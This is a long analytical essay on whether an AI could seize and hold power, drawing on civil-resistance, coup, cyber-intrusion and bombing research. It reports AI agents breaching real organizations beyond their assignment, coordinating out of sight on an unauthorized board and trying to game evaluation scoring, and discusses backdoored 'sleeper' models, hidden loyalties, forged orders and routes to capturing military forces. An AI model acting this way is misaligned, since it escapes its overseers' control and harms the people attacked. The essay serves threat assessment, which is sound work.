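Civil resistance has become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that about 65 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 per cent had done so since 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at 8 per cent. More recently, Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reported that about 90 per cent of mass movements for democracy had been defeated since 2010. That figure covers only movements demanding democracy, so it does not necessarily mean that success rates have fallen further since 2020.

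Chenoweth's explanations include smaller movements, governments that have learned to divide their opponents, and too much reliance on street demonstrations. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010. In an interview on Harvard's PolicyCast, Chenoweth said there was no evidence that protests succeed without other forms of nonviolent resistance. Strikes show public anger as marches do, but they also withhold work that a ruler needs.

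### Whose refusal matters

Studies suggest that industrial workers are especially important to civil resistance. *Manufacturing Dissent* (Butcher and Svensson, 2016) found that large nonviolent campaigns were more likely to begin in countries where manufacturing made up more of the economy. *Who Revolts?* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019) examined data on the social make-up of movements against governments since 1900 and found that those dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle class were more likely to lead to democracy. The pattern was more consistent for the workers.

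Factory workers already know one another, often belong to unions and can stop production by staying at home. But industrial countries also tend to have bigger cities and more schooling, so the studies cannot isolate the effect of the power to strike. If that power explains much of the pattern, automation would weaken resistance to human rulers as well as to AI.

Soldiers and police can also withhold their work. Stephan and Chenoweth found that among campaigns facing a violent crackdown, large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled the odds of success. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this would raise a 25 per cent chance to about 60 per cent. It is hard to tell how far defections cause success, because soldiers may also desert a government when they see that it is losing. Defections occurred in about 52 per cent of successful nonviolent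 campaigns, so many movements won without them. Nonviolent methods did not make defections significantly more likely, contrary to what Stephan and Chenoweth had expected.

Critics of Sharp object that a ruthless ruler can kill those who refuse to obey. The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace's *Power in Nonviolence Theory* replies that such a ruler still needs the consent of the functionaries who serve him. Resistance works best when those functionaries have some sympathy for the resisters. In Bahrain, most protesters were Shia, while the monarchy had recruited its security forces largely from the Sunni minority and from abroad. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also sent forces to support the monarchy. When unions called a general strike, employers dismissed several thousand workers. The reply would fail completely against an AI whose automated forces cannot refuse its orders.

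### Rulers who live on oil

Bahrain's government also got most of its revenue from oil and gas. Such governments are the closest observed case to a ruler who does not need people, because they can pay their police without taxing a productive population. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that low taxes and generous spending reduce the demand for a say in government, that oil money pays for repression, and that an oil economy moves fewer people into the industrial and service jobs that give them bargaining power.

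Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) disputed that oil is the cause. They followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies. If they are right, oil weakens the public's position only when the ruler receives the money.

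Even an oil-funded ruler needs people to run the wells. In autumn 1978 about 37,000 Iranian oil workers, or 0.1 per cent of the population, went on strike and cut production from 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. The Shah left the country in January, and his army declared itself neutral the next month. In Venezuela, however, a strike at the state oil company in 2002 and 2003 failed. President Hugo Chávez dismissed about 18,000 employees, nearly half of the workforce, and kept production going with loyal staff, soldiers and retired workers. He stayed in office until he died ten years later.

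A small group of essential workers can have enormous power, but a ruler may find them easier to replace or control than a larger group. An AI could help replacements learn quickly by talking them through each task. It might then break a strike by skilled workers well before it had robots that could do their jobs.

### When no one's work is needed

Two essays from 2025 argue that people could lose this bargaining power without any AI trying to seize control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues observe that economies and states serve human interests partly because they cannot run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, companies and governments have less reason to look after them. Competition pushes each company or state to keep replacing people even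 if nobody wants the overall result. Richer, more automated institutions can then influence laws and culture in their own favour.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument by comparing AI to oil. They argue that governments and companies that earn their income from AI would have less reason to educate, employ or listen to people. Drago and Laine focus on the incentives of powerful humans. Their remedies include defences against AI disasters that do not require concentrating control, AI tools that make individual workers more valuable, and stronger democratic institutions.

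Norway is a counterexample to the strongest form of the comparison with oil, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and it remained one. Democracies also look after pensioners, who have no labour to withhold. But pensioners vote, and they have children who work, serve in the army and would object if the state abandoned them, so their treatment is weak evidence about a society in which nobody can put that pressure on the state. Another reply is that people could own AI systems or elect governments that tax those systems, and could have loyal AIs to represent their interests. This would work only if courts, elections and property rights kept functioning after AIs replaced the human officials who enforce them.

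These replies are less reassuring if an AI has already seized power, because it could ignore a court or cancel an election. What people could still withhold would then depend on how much work had been automated.

| What people withhold | While the AI needs human workers | Once machines do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Labour in power stations, mines and factories | Can shut down its servers or stop it growing | No effect |
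| Specialist skills | Strong at first, weaker as the AI coaches replacements | No effect |
| Loyalty of police and soldiers | Strong if people do the enforcing | No effect if machines do it |
| Belief in the AI's right to rule | Makes people harder to govern | Matters only if the AI wants willing subjects |

People could lose one of these and still have others. An AI that automated its police before its chip factories could force people to work, but slow or bad work would still harm it. Or it might automate its factories while still relying on human soldiers. Partial automation can also leave workers with a great deal of power. If keeping the servers running takes 100 different tasks and robots can do 99 of them, the people who do the last one can still shut the servers down.

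Strikes would also take effect at different speeds. Many data centres keep enough diesel for only a day or two of backup power, so a strike by fuel suppliers and power workers could hurt an AI within days. But the strikers' families need electricity too, and the AI could cut off homes before its servers. A strike at a chip factory might take years to have much effect, because installed chips keep working. If the AI could automate the factory in that time, the strike would fail. Resisters would therefore have reason to act early and focus on the power supply. They could win quickly, since Sharp notes that nonviolent campaigns have sometimes succeeded within weeks or days.

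### Strikes and sabotage

A strike withholds the work that keeps equipment running, while sabotage destroys the equipment. The Satyagraha Foundation's *The Technique of Nonviolent Action* makes a similar distinction between wrecking an enemy's factories and transport and denying him the human cooperation he needs. Strikers can bargain by offering to return to work, whereas saboteurs can offer to stop but can't restore a transformer they have already burnt.

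A strike would not hurt an AI that no longer needed workers, but the AI would still need cables, cooling water and transformers, which people could damage if they could reach them. Large transformers often take more than a year to replace. Movements against human rulers have a strong reason to avoid sabotage, because it can lose them the sympathy of soldiers and the public. That reason is weaker against a ruler guarded by machines, which have no sympathy to lose. But saboteurs would have to get past those machines and risk reprisals from an AI that might not need people alive.

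## Coup data: how few people it takes to seize a state

A few hundred soldiers have sometimes overthrown a government in a day, while a nationwide strike needs hundreds of thousands or millions of people. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other elites inside the state to remove its chief executive, and counts it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. This definition excludes revolutions, foreign invasions and "self-coups", in which a sitting leader takes powers that the law does not give him.

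Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227, almost half, succeeded. Coups were most common in the mid-1960s. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) puts the total since 1950 at more than 490, so the average seems to have fallen from more than seven attempts a year before 2011 to about two since. Africa has recently been an exception. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* lists ten successful coups there between August 2020 and November 2025.

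The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. Plotters succeeded in 54 per cent of the cases in which they acted, or 41 per cent if the conspiracies count as failures. The data omit plots that nobody discovered. Plotters also tend to wait until they think they can win, so the roughly even odds among those who acted cannot be assumed to apply to anyone who might try.

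### Why a few people can be enough

The strategist Edward Luttwak gave the classic explanation of how a small group can seize a state in *Coup d'État* (1968). Plotters take over a small but vital part of the state and use it to cut the government off from the rest. Most officials and soldiers play no part, because they habitually obey whoever holds the office above them. Luttwak thought this could work only where few people take part in politics, no foreign power would rescue the government, and one centre holds most of the power. In a federal country, plotters who took the capital would still face regional governments with their own police.

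*Seizing Power* (Singh, 2014) uses data on 471 coup attempts and 300 hours of interviews with participants to explain why the rest of the army does not crush the plotters. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person does best by choosing what the others choose. Officers want above all to avoid a civil war and to be on the winning side, so they join the side they expect to win.

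A simple version of the game shows how this can outweigh their politics. Suppose an officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability p. If he joins it, his chance of ending up on the winning side is p, and if he stays loyal it is 1 − p. Let S be how much better off he is among the winners than among the losers, and v how much he would prefer to support the government if his own fate did not depend on the choice. He joins the coup if

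(2p − 1) × S > v, which means p > ½ + v ÷ 2S.

If loyalty to the government matters a tenth as much to an officer as being on the winning side, he joins the coup once he thinks it has more than a 55 per cent chance of success. When the losers face prison or death, being on the winning side matters so much that even loyal officers may change sides. Each one who does makes the coup look stronger to the others.

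Niger's coup of July 2023 fits this account. General Abdourahamane Tchiani commanded the presidential guard, which detained the president, Mohamed Bazoum. The regular army was much larger and could have attacked the guard, but a day later the army's commanders announced that they would support the coup to avoid a deadly clash between the forces.

The Soviet plotters of August 1991 had far more firepower but failed. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, and they sent tanks into Moscow while holding President Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea. But they looked nervous at a televised press conference and left Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, free to denounce them from the top of a tank, which state television showed. Units meant to storm the Russian parliament held back, and the coup collapsed within three days.

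Singh found a strong correlation between a coup's success and the plotters' ability to appear in control. Plotters with wide support also find it easier to look confident, so the correlation does not prove that appearances decide coups. Force matters too, since it shapes what officers expect. But if Singh is partly right, an AI that could forge messages or imitate commanders might sway a coup without many weapons. Officers who knew about such forgeries might refuse to move until they had spoken to someone in person, and the delay would usually help the government.

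### Rich countries and rival forces

Only 12 of Powell and Thyne's 457 coup attempts were in Europe, compared with 169 in Africa and 145 in the Americas. *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (John Londregan and Keith Poole, 1990) found that coups were about 21 times as likely in the poorest countries as in the richest. The United States, which has much of the world's advanced AI hardware, has never had a successful coup. The even odds of success in the data therefore come almost entirely from countries very unlike the United States.

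Many rulers also protect themselves by keeping armed forces outside the army's chain of command, such as a presidential guard or militarized police, a practice called counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin compiled data on security forces in 110 countries for *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) and found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts more likely to fail. Plotters have more units to win over, and the rival force has its own reasons to resist. But creating a new force can anger the army enough to provoke a coup, and fighting between the two can grow into a civil war.

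Niger's presidential guard overthrew President Bazoum in 2023 and protected his successor, Tchiani, from a mutiny three years later. On 29 August 2026, soldiers attacked the presidential palace, state television and an air base in the capital, Niamey. State media put their number in the hundreds, according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). The guard defeated them within a day, with help from Russian troops who had drones. Many of the mutineers were young soldiers from the front line against jihadist insurgents, and allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* reports that the guard had been getting the best equipment and the safest postings.

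That attempt also shows how little a coup may change. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou points out that Tchiani justified his own coup by citing the government's failure to defeat the insurgents, but that the violence grew worse under him. He had taken control of Niger's army and ministries, but they were no stronger than before. Even so, only one leader of the ten African coups, Burkina Faso's Paul-Henri Damiba, had lost power by early December 2025, although two of the others had held it for less than three months.

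The leaders of a successful coup take over a state whose staff keep coming to work, so they do not have to build a tax office, police force or power grid. If the staff stay away, the plotters control little more than the buildings they occupy. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up after four days.

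### Coups with automated forces

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this dependence on other people. They describe three dangers:

- A head of state or commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. No one would then be in a position to refuse an illegal order.
- Someone at an AI company could secretly train its systems to serve him. Governments and armies might then adopt the systems without knowing about this hidden loyalty.
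- A few people could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

South Korea illustrates what such a leader would gain. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers carried out their orders half-heartedly, which robots loyal to Yoon would not have done, and 190 legislators got inside and voted the decree down within hours.

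Such robots would need very little sustainment, because a coup needs force for only about a day. If the machines fail every 100 working hours on average, as in the earlier illustration, and at a constant rate, 89 per cent of them will still be working after 12 hours without repair, but only 19 per cent after a week of continuous work. The logistics argument is therefore at its weakest for a coup. Afterwards, the captured state's mechanics can repair the machines, provided they accept the new ruler.

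Experiments offer some evidence for secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure computer code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. Neither experiment involved loyalty to a person, and a plotter would have tried harder to hide such a loyalty.

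Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that independent experts audit AI systems for hidden loyalties, that armies buy from several suppliers, and that no single official control a large share of automated forces. De Bruin's findings support the last two proposals, since rival AI systems could serve the same purpose as rival guards. The third danger, a monopoly on access to a powerful system, is harder to reduce, because giving more people access also gives more people the chance to misuse the system.

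The argument assumes that governments will automate their forces before they install safeguards against coups. They may not, and AI could even make a coup harder. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents that refuse illegal orders. In its constitution for its Claude models (2026), Anthropic similarly asks them not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. A machine that reliably refused would be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. But anyone able to retrain the model could remove the rule, and leaders who stage self-coups usually claim to be acting legally.

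### When the AI acts for itself

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson discusses the threat of people using AI to take power. An AI acting for itself would lack the rank and recognizable face that let officials know whom to obey when a general leads a coup. Officers who discovered that an AI was giving the orders would also have a strong common reason to resist. It would have to hide, work through a human leader, or rely on machines that already obeyed it. But it would not need a disloyal engineer to plant a hidden aim if training had accidentally given it one.

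A human coup could also turn into an AI takeover. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a person attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power. The plotter would have to trust the AI with the operation and could hardly use other people to control it at the same time. The participant acknowledges that if the AI then handed power back, this would be evidence that it was obedient, but testing its obedience this way would be extremely risky.

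An AI that ruled through a state could also face a coup itself, if the engineers who ran its data centres turned against it.

### From one state to the world

Napoleon Bonaparte took control of the French state in a coup in 1799, but he needed its armies to conquer much of the rest of Europe. Russia, Britain, Prussia and Austria eventually combined to defeat him.

An AI that captured even the strongest state would still have to control people outside it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the United States accounted for about 37 per cent of world military spending in 2024, but the country has only about 4 per cent of the world's people. Its armed forces, including reserves, have about 2 million members, far fewer than the tens of millions of guards needed to police everyone else by force. The AI could recruit foreign allies, as Cortés and the East India Company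 did, but it would have to keep them loyal.

Eight other states have nuclear weapons. The captured state's arsenal would protect the AI from invasion, while the other arsenals would make it dangerous for the AI to invade those eight states. An AI might not care about losing American cities, but it would presumably care about its data centres and power stations, which other states could threaten to destroy. Deterrence would be less useful against an AI that ruled in secret, because foreign governments would not know whom to deter.

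A large technological lead might also weaken deterrence. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate missiles are already making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), doubt that AI will make a disarming first strike reliable, because an attacker would have to destroy nearly every submarine, mobile launcher and silo at once, with no chance to rehearse. Their view seems more plausible for the near future, but it is less reassuring about an AI with decades of extra research behind it.

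The AI might instead avoid war and let its state outgrow the others, a possibility Davidson examines in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). If a country that produces 25 per cent of the world's output grew by 30 per cent a year while the rest grew by 3 per cent, it would produce 90 per cent after about 14 years. If its output doubled every year, it would reach that share in five. Other countries could use that time to copy its technology, cut off its imports or attack, so this route depends on whether they see the growth as a threat.

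Capturing several states at once would avoid the border problem, but the odds are poor if each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If each attempt had a 50 percent chance of success, an AI would capture all nine nuclear-armed states once in 512 tries, and the first failure would alert the others. The odds would be much better if the same AI system already worked inside many governments, because one hidden flaw could then compromise them all. But the United States and China, at least, have strong reasons not to run their armed forces on each other's software.

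## Security tests, intrusions and crisis exercises: whether an AI could capture existing forces

An AI that took command of existing weapons would not need to build an army or win over the officers who run one. How hard this would be depends on what "taking over" a military system means. An intruder could read the information in a system, disrupt its work for a while, disable it until someone repairs it, or command it. Commanding a system means making it do what the intruder wants, and keeping this up while its owners try to stop it.

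Orders reach a weapon through a chain of computers, radios and people. Suppose the chain has five links and an intruder has an independent 20 per cent chance of taking over each one. The intruder then has a 67 per cent chance of taking over at least one link, which may be enough to stop orders from arriving, but only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of taking over all five. In practice, one flaw can open several links, but breaking the chain is still much easier than controlling all of it.

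Many military networks have no connection to the internet. An intruder may get a program across that gap once, but can't then steer it from outside or see how the defenders react. A capable AI could in principle send a copy of itself across, though most weapons carry computers far too small to run such a copy.

Orders also need an authentication code, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, and an AI that tried 10^18 every second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all. Intelligence doesn't help with guessing, so the AI would have to find a mistake in the software or get the key from a machine or person that holds it.

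Armed forces own equipment from several decades and many manufacturers, and an attack that exploits a flaw in one model seldom works on another. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, counts 173 systems that this office alone supervises.

Most weapons also have crews, who can ignore an order, disconnect a radio or switch to manual control. In December 2015, intruders got into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. The intruders' control lasted only until staff went to the substations and worked the switches by hand, which restored power within about six hours.

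### What the Pentagon's testers could do

The best-known public audit is GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), which drew on tests of American weapons between 2012 and 2017. Using fairly simple tools, testers took control of systems and worked largely unnoticed. One team stayed inside for several weeks, and another went unnoticed without trying to hide. In one test the warning system detected the intruders, but operators ignored its alarm because it was always on. When testers forced another system to restart, the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. One weapon still had 19 of the 20 flaws that an earlier assessment had found.

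These weapons were still under development, and their makers may have fixed the flaws before delivery. Some programme officials objected that the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Test organizations replied that most tests last days or weeks (one team had only 41 hours), while a determined enemy could spend months or years on a weapon.

For the question of capture, the testers' limited network access matters more than their limited time. One team was not allowed to attack the contractor's own network, another could not use classified networks to reach the weapon, and others had to simulate the weapon's outside connections. The tests therefore show that intruders could control parts of a weapon once they had a way in. They provide much less evidence about whether an intruder could get in from outside, and none about whether it could direct hundreds of weapons together.

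Later reviews describe partial progress. GAO found that some weapon contracts had unclear cybersecurity requirements or none at all, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress*. After its fiscal 2022 assessments, DOT&E endorsed the assumption that enemies had already breached the Pentagon's networks, and said it had too few people to imitate a hostile state's best hackers. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E found that relatively simple radio attacks critically disrupted missions.

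The office's newest report rates 12 systems on whether they can survive the threats they would face in combat. Six could, two partly could and four could not, and the shortfalls were mainly due to weaknesses to cyberattack. Over the previous nine years only 30 per cent had passed, but 12 systems are too few to establish a trend. The office considered only 16 of 26 test programmes fully adequate, and some networks were still off limits to cyber testers. DOT&E reports separately that it also had too little data to judge whether the systems US Cyber Command uses for its own operations would withstand an attack. Most results for individual weapons are classified, so the public can't tell how often testers gained command and how often they only caused disruption.

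Fewer people now do this checking. In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered the test office to cut its staff, according to GAO (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the cuts limit how deeply and broadly the office can examine new weapons, including those on a fast track that skips parts of the usual process.

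### What real intrusions achieved

Intruders have often managed to read confidential files. In the 2014 breach of the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on American federal employees, hackers took the files of 4.2 million employees and security-clearance information on 21 million people. They were inside the agency's network for at least 14 months. Files like these could help an AI choose officers to blackmail or imitate.

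Stuxnet, the best-known case of disabling, was a program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. Around 2009 and 2010, it wrecked about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant while the operators saw normal readings. The plant had no internet connection, so the program had to act without live instructions. Iran replaced the machines within about a year. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that such attacks take so much expertise and intelligence work that they favour strong states over weak ones. An AI could supply much of the expertise, but it would still need to know what was inside a closed plant and have a way to get a program in.

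Russia's cyberattack on the satellite company Viasat came about an hour before its troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It knocked out tens of thousands of modems across Europe, including some that the Ukrainian armed forces used. Some 5,800 German wind turbines lost their remote monitoring but kept generating electricity. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems over the following weeks. Ukraine's army kept fighting despite the attack. A Ukrainian official first called it a huge loss of communications, but later said that the army had mostly relied on landlines.

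In 2011, Iran announced that it had taken over an American surveillance drone in flight and landed it. This is the closest claim to an intruder commanding enemy forces, but American officials disputed it. Even if the claim is true, Iran gained one unarmed aircraft that it could not send on another mission. There is no public record of an intruder directing an enemy's armed units in battle. But states have good reason to keep such access secret until a war, so they may be able to do more than the public record suggests.

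### What AI systems could do by late 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. The 2025 version of the company's safety framework reserved that level for models that could either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The rating is OpenAI's own, and the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests.

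The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, without the filters that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through a company they depend on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and their targets were outside the model's assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs. The test was entirely simulated, but it involved a kind of route, such as a contractor's network, that military testers have sometimes had to leave out.

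In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of about 1,200 agents when some of them breached a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, according to *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026).

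In these incidents, AI systems attacked real targets in large coordinated groups without orders from a person, which many people had doubted they would do. The incidents are weaker evidence that an AI could capture an army, because the known victims ran ordinary business systems, which connect to the internet and let staff change almost everything remotely. None of the agents had to break into an isolated network, produce a launch code or get a crew to load a weapon.

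AI could become able to disable military equipment sooner than it could command it. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws, but a flaw that a software company can fix in hours may remain in a weapon for years. If AI systems discover flaws much faster than armed forces can repair them, old equipment will become easier to disrupt and disable. To command it, an AI would still have to overcome its isolation from networks, its secret keys and its human crews.

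### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear forces have the strictest safeguards, because their owners have spent decades worrying about rogue officers. An American launch order carries codes that crews check against their own sealed copies. For land-based missiles, two officers in each of two separate launch centres normally have to act together. Many warheads also have coded locks that prevent them from exploding without authorization. An AI inside the communications network would therefore not have the codes or control the crews.

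Instead of seizing nuclear weapons, an AI might try to deceive the people who control them. In November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, saw no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. An AI would have had to falsify data from several independent sensors consistently to fool them. But leaders have only minutes to decide, and even a small chance of success would be dangerous if the AI could try repeatedly. Such a deception could start a nuclear war, though it would not give the AI control of the missiles.

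In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar cite statements like this as evidence that nuclear states do not want to give AI launch authority. The statements cover the final decision but do not rule out AI in the warning and planning systems that leaders rely on to make it. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to order retaliation if its leaders died, although by most accounts officers in a bunker had to approve the launch.

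### Authority that armed forces hand over

If armed forces gave an AI the access it needed, it would not have to break in. It would have valid keys and a place on the isolated network, and crews would expect orders from it. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force and includes a project to develop AI agents for planning campaigns and managing battles. A month earlier, the Pentagon had opened a platform that offers commercial AI models to its roughly 3 million staff.

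The Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. A person who approves hundreds of targets a day on an AI's advice may exercise little judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk in response. OpenAI then agreed to supply models for classified networks, and said its agreement kept humans responsible for the use of force. The dispute suggests that limits on military use of AI depend partly on contracts, which either side can renegotiate.

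Military software often arrives late, which slows this route to capturing existing forces. The US Air Force is developing a cloud-based command system and has tested new releases every quarter since June 2023. It completed a fuller assessment only in September 2025, about a year behind schedule, because the software was not ready. But systems like this connect many sensors and weapons to a common network, which removes some of the incompatibility that protects them now.

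Dubber and Lazar expect competition to push states into using autonomous cyber weapons before they have fully tested them. They think smaller powers may want a "cyber dead hand", an automatic system that would retaliate even if an attack had killed or cut off the government. To deter an enemy, such a system would have to be hard for that enemy to disable, so its owners might also find it hard to switch off.

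An AI is more likely to gain command if people hand it authority than if it has to hack every weapon separately. A handover is also slower and easier to see, and an AI that plans supply convoys does not automatically control missiles. Governments could reduce the risk by buying AI systems from several suppliers, a safeguard already proposed against AI-enabled coups, and by requiring a separate human key for the most destructive weapons. It is uncertain whether they will take these precautions when a rival seems to be automating faster.

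### A crisis exercise with rogue agents

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) bears on how quickly a government could respond to an attempted capture. It reports four runs of a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which began in spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis. They had to respond to a cyberattack that had turned vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems against the public, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

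Each run took two hours and needed no preparation. The four groups had 50 members. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including seven at the most senior level, and the other 33 were analysts. One group consisted entirely of officials, while another had only one.

In every run the participants got stuck on who was behind the attack. They wanted to prepare for war around Taiwan if it was China, but wanted China's help to shut down networks if it was a rogue AI, and they could hardly do both. They also wanted to switch off the dangerous machines and leave the rest running, but they did not know which machines were dangerous or whether the government could switch them off. The government would have needed help from the companies that made and operated the machines, some of them foreign. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phones and networks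 it would use to coordinate the response. Two groups discussed whether to ask civilians to destroy robots, but could not agree.

Some actions made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications. Once the groups knew about the rogue agents, they all wanted to strike back but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area.

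The exercise can't show that an AI could do any of this, because its designers wrote the AI's success into the scenario. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but by then the agents had already spread everywhere in the scenario. RAND's notetakers were also looking for abilities and plans that the government lacked, so they were likely to find many. Two hours of discussion among people without real staff or intelligence reports is a poor guide to how well they would do over several weeks.

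The exercise is better evidence of confusion, because the officials knew their agencies and still could not name the systems they would need to shut down. The Hugging Face breach later supported the concern about attribution, since OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents. Participants in all four runs also wanted a way to talk to China about a rogue AI. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reports in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

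### How long captured forces would keep working

If an AI gained command of a large force and its crews found out, missiles already in their launchers could still fire once, and armed drones already in the air could finish their missions. After that, the force would last only as long as its scarcest supply. The US Marine Corps's new amphibious vehicle with a 30 mm cannon carries two days of supplies and up to 300 cannon rounds. A hundred of them would have at most 30,000 rounds before somebody had to reload them. Crews who opposed the AI could disable the force sooner by draining fuel or removing ammunition.

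Ships would be even harder for an AI to use. The US Navy designed its newest oilers, which refuel other ships at sea, for a crew of 95. In tests, they had too few people aboard to try refuelling at full capacity. An AI that took over an oiler's navigation system might run it aground or send it the wrong way, but it could not connect the hoses needed to refuel other ships.

Capture by force is therefore much more useful for a single strike than for a long campaign. A hundred missiles that fire once can do terrible damage, and an AI might use them to threaten a government or stop other forces from reacting, but it could not use them to patrol cities afterwards.

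A capture that nobody noticed could last far longer, because crews would go on refuelling, loading and repairing. But the AI would have to give orders that seemed reasonable, and it would have less time as they became more obviously hostile. This limit would weaken if armed forces automated loading, refuelling and repair along with command.

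## Bombing records: whether destruction makes societies submit

An AI that could destroy cities or power stations but had no army to occupy them might try to rule by threat. If people gave in to avoid further damage, the AI would need far fewer guards. For more than a century, air forces have tried to win wars from a distance, either by hurting civilians (punishment) or by removing the enemy's ability to win (denial).

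Early theorists expected bombing to make societies submit quickly. The Italian general Giulio Douhet doubted that any government could keep order and production going under heavy bombing. Hugh Trenchard, later head of Britain's Royal Air Force, claimed that bombing did 20 times as much damage to morale as to property, though according to a TED article, it is unclear where he got the figure. For bombing to work this way, suffering has to make people want to give in, and they have to be able to make their government do so.

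### Germany under bombing

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945, reprinted 1987) sent investigators into Germany behind the advancing armies to examine factories, seize records and question thousands of people. It estimates that Allied bombing killed at least 305,000 people there and left 7.5 million homeless. The bombing largely destroyed Germans' faith in victory, and the Survey concludes that they would have voted to leave the war well before the surrender if they had been free to. But they lived in a police state, and most kept going to work. Germany fought on until Allied armies had overrun it.

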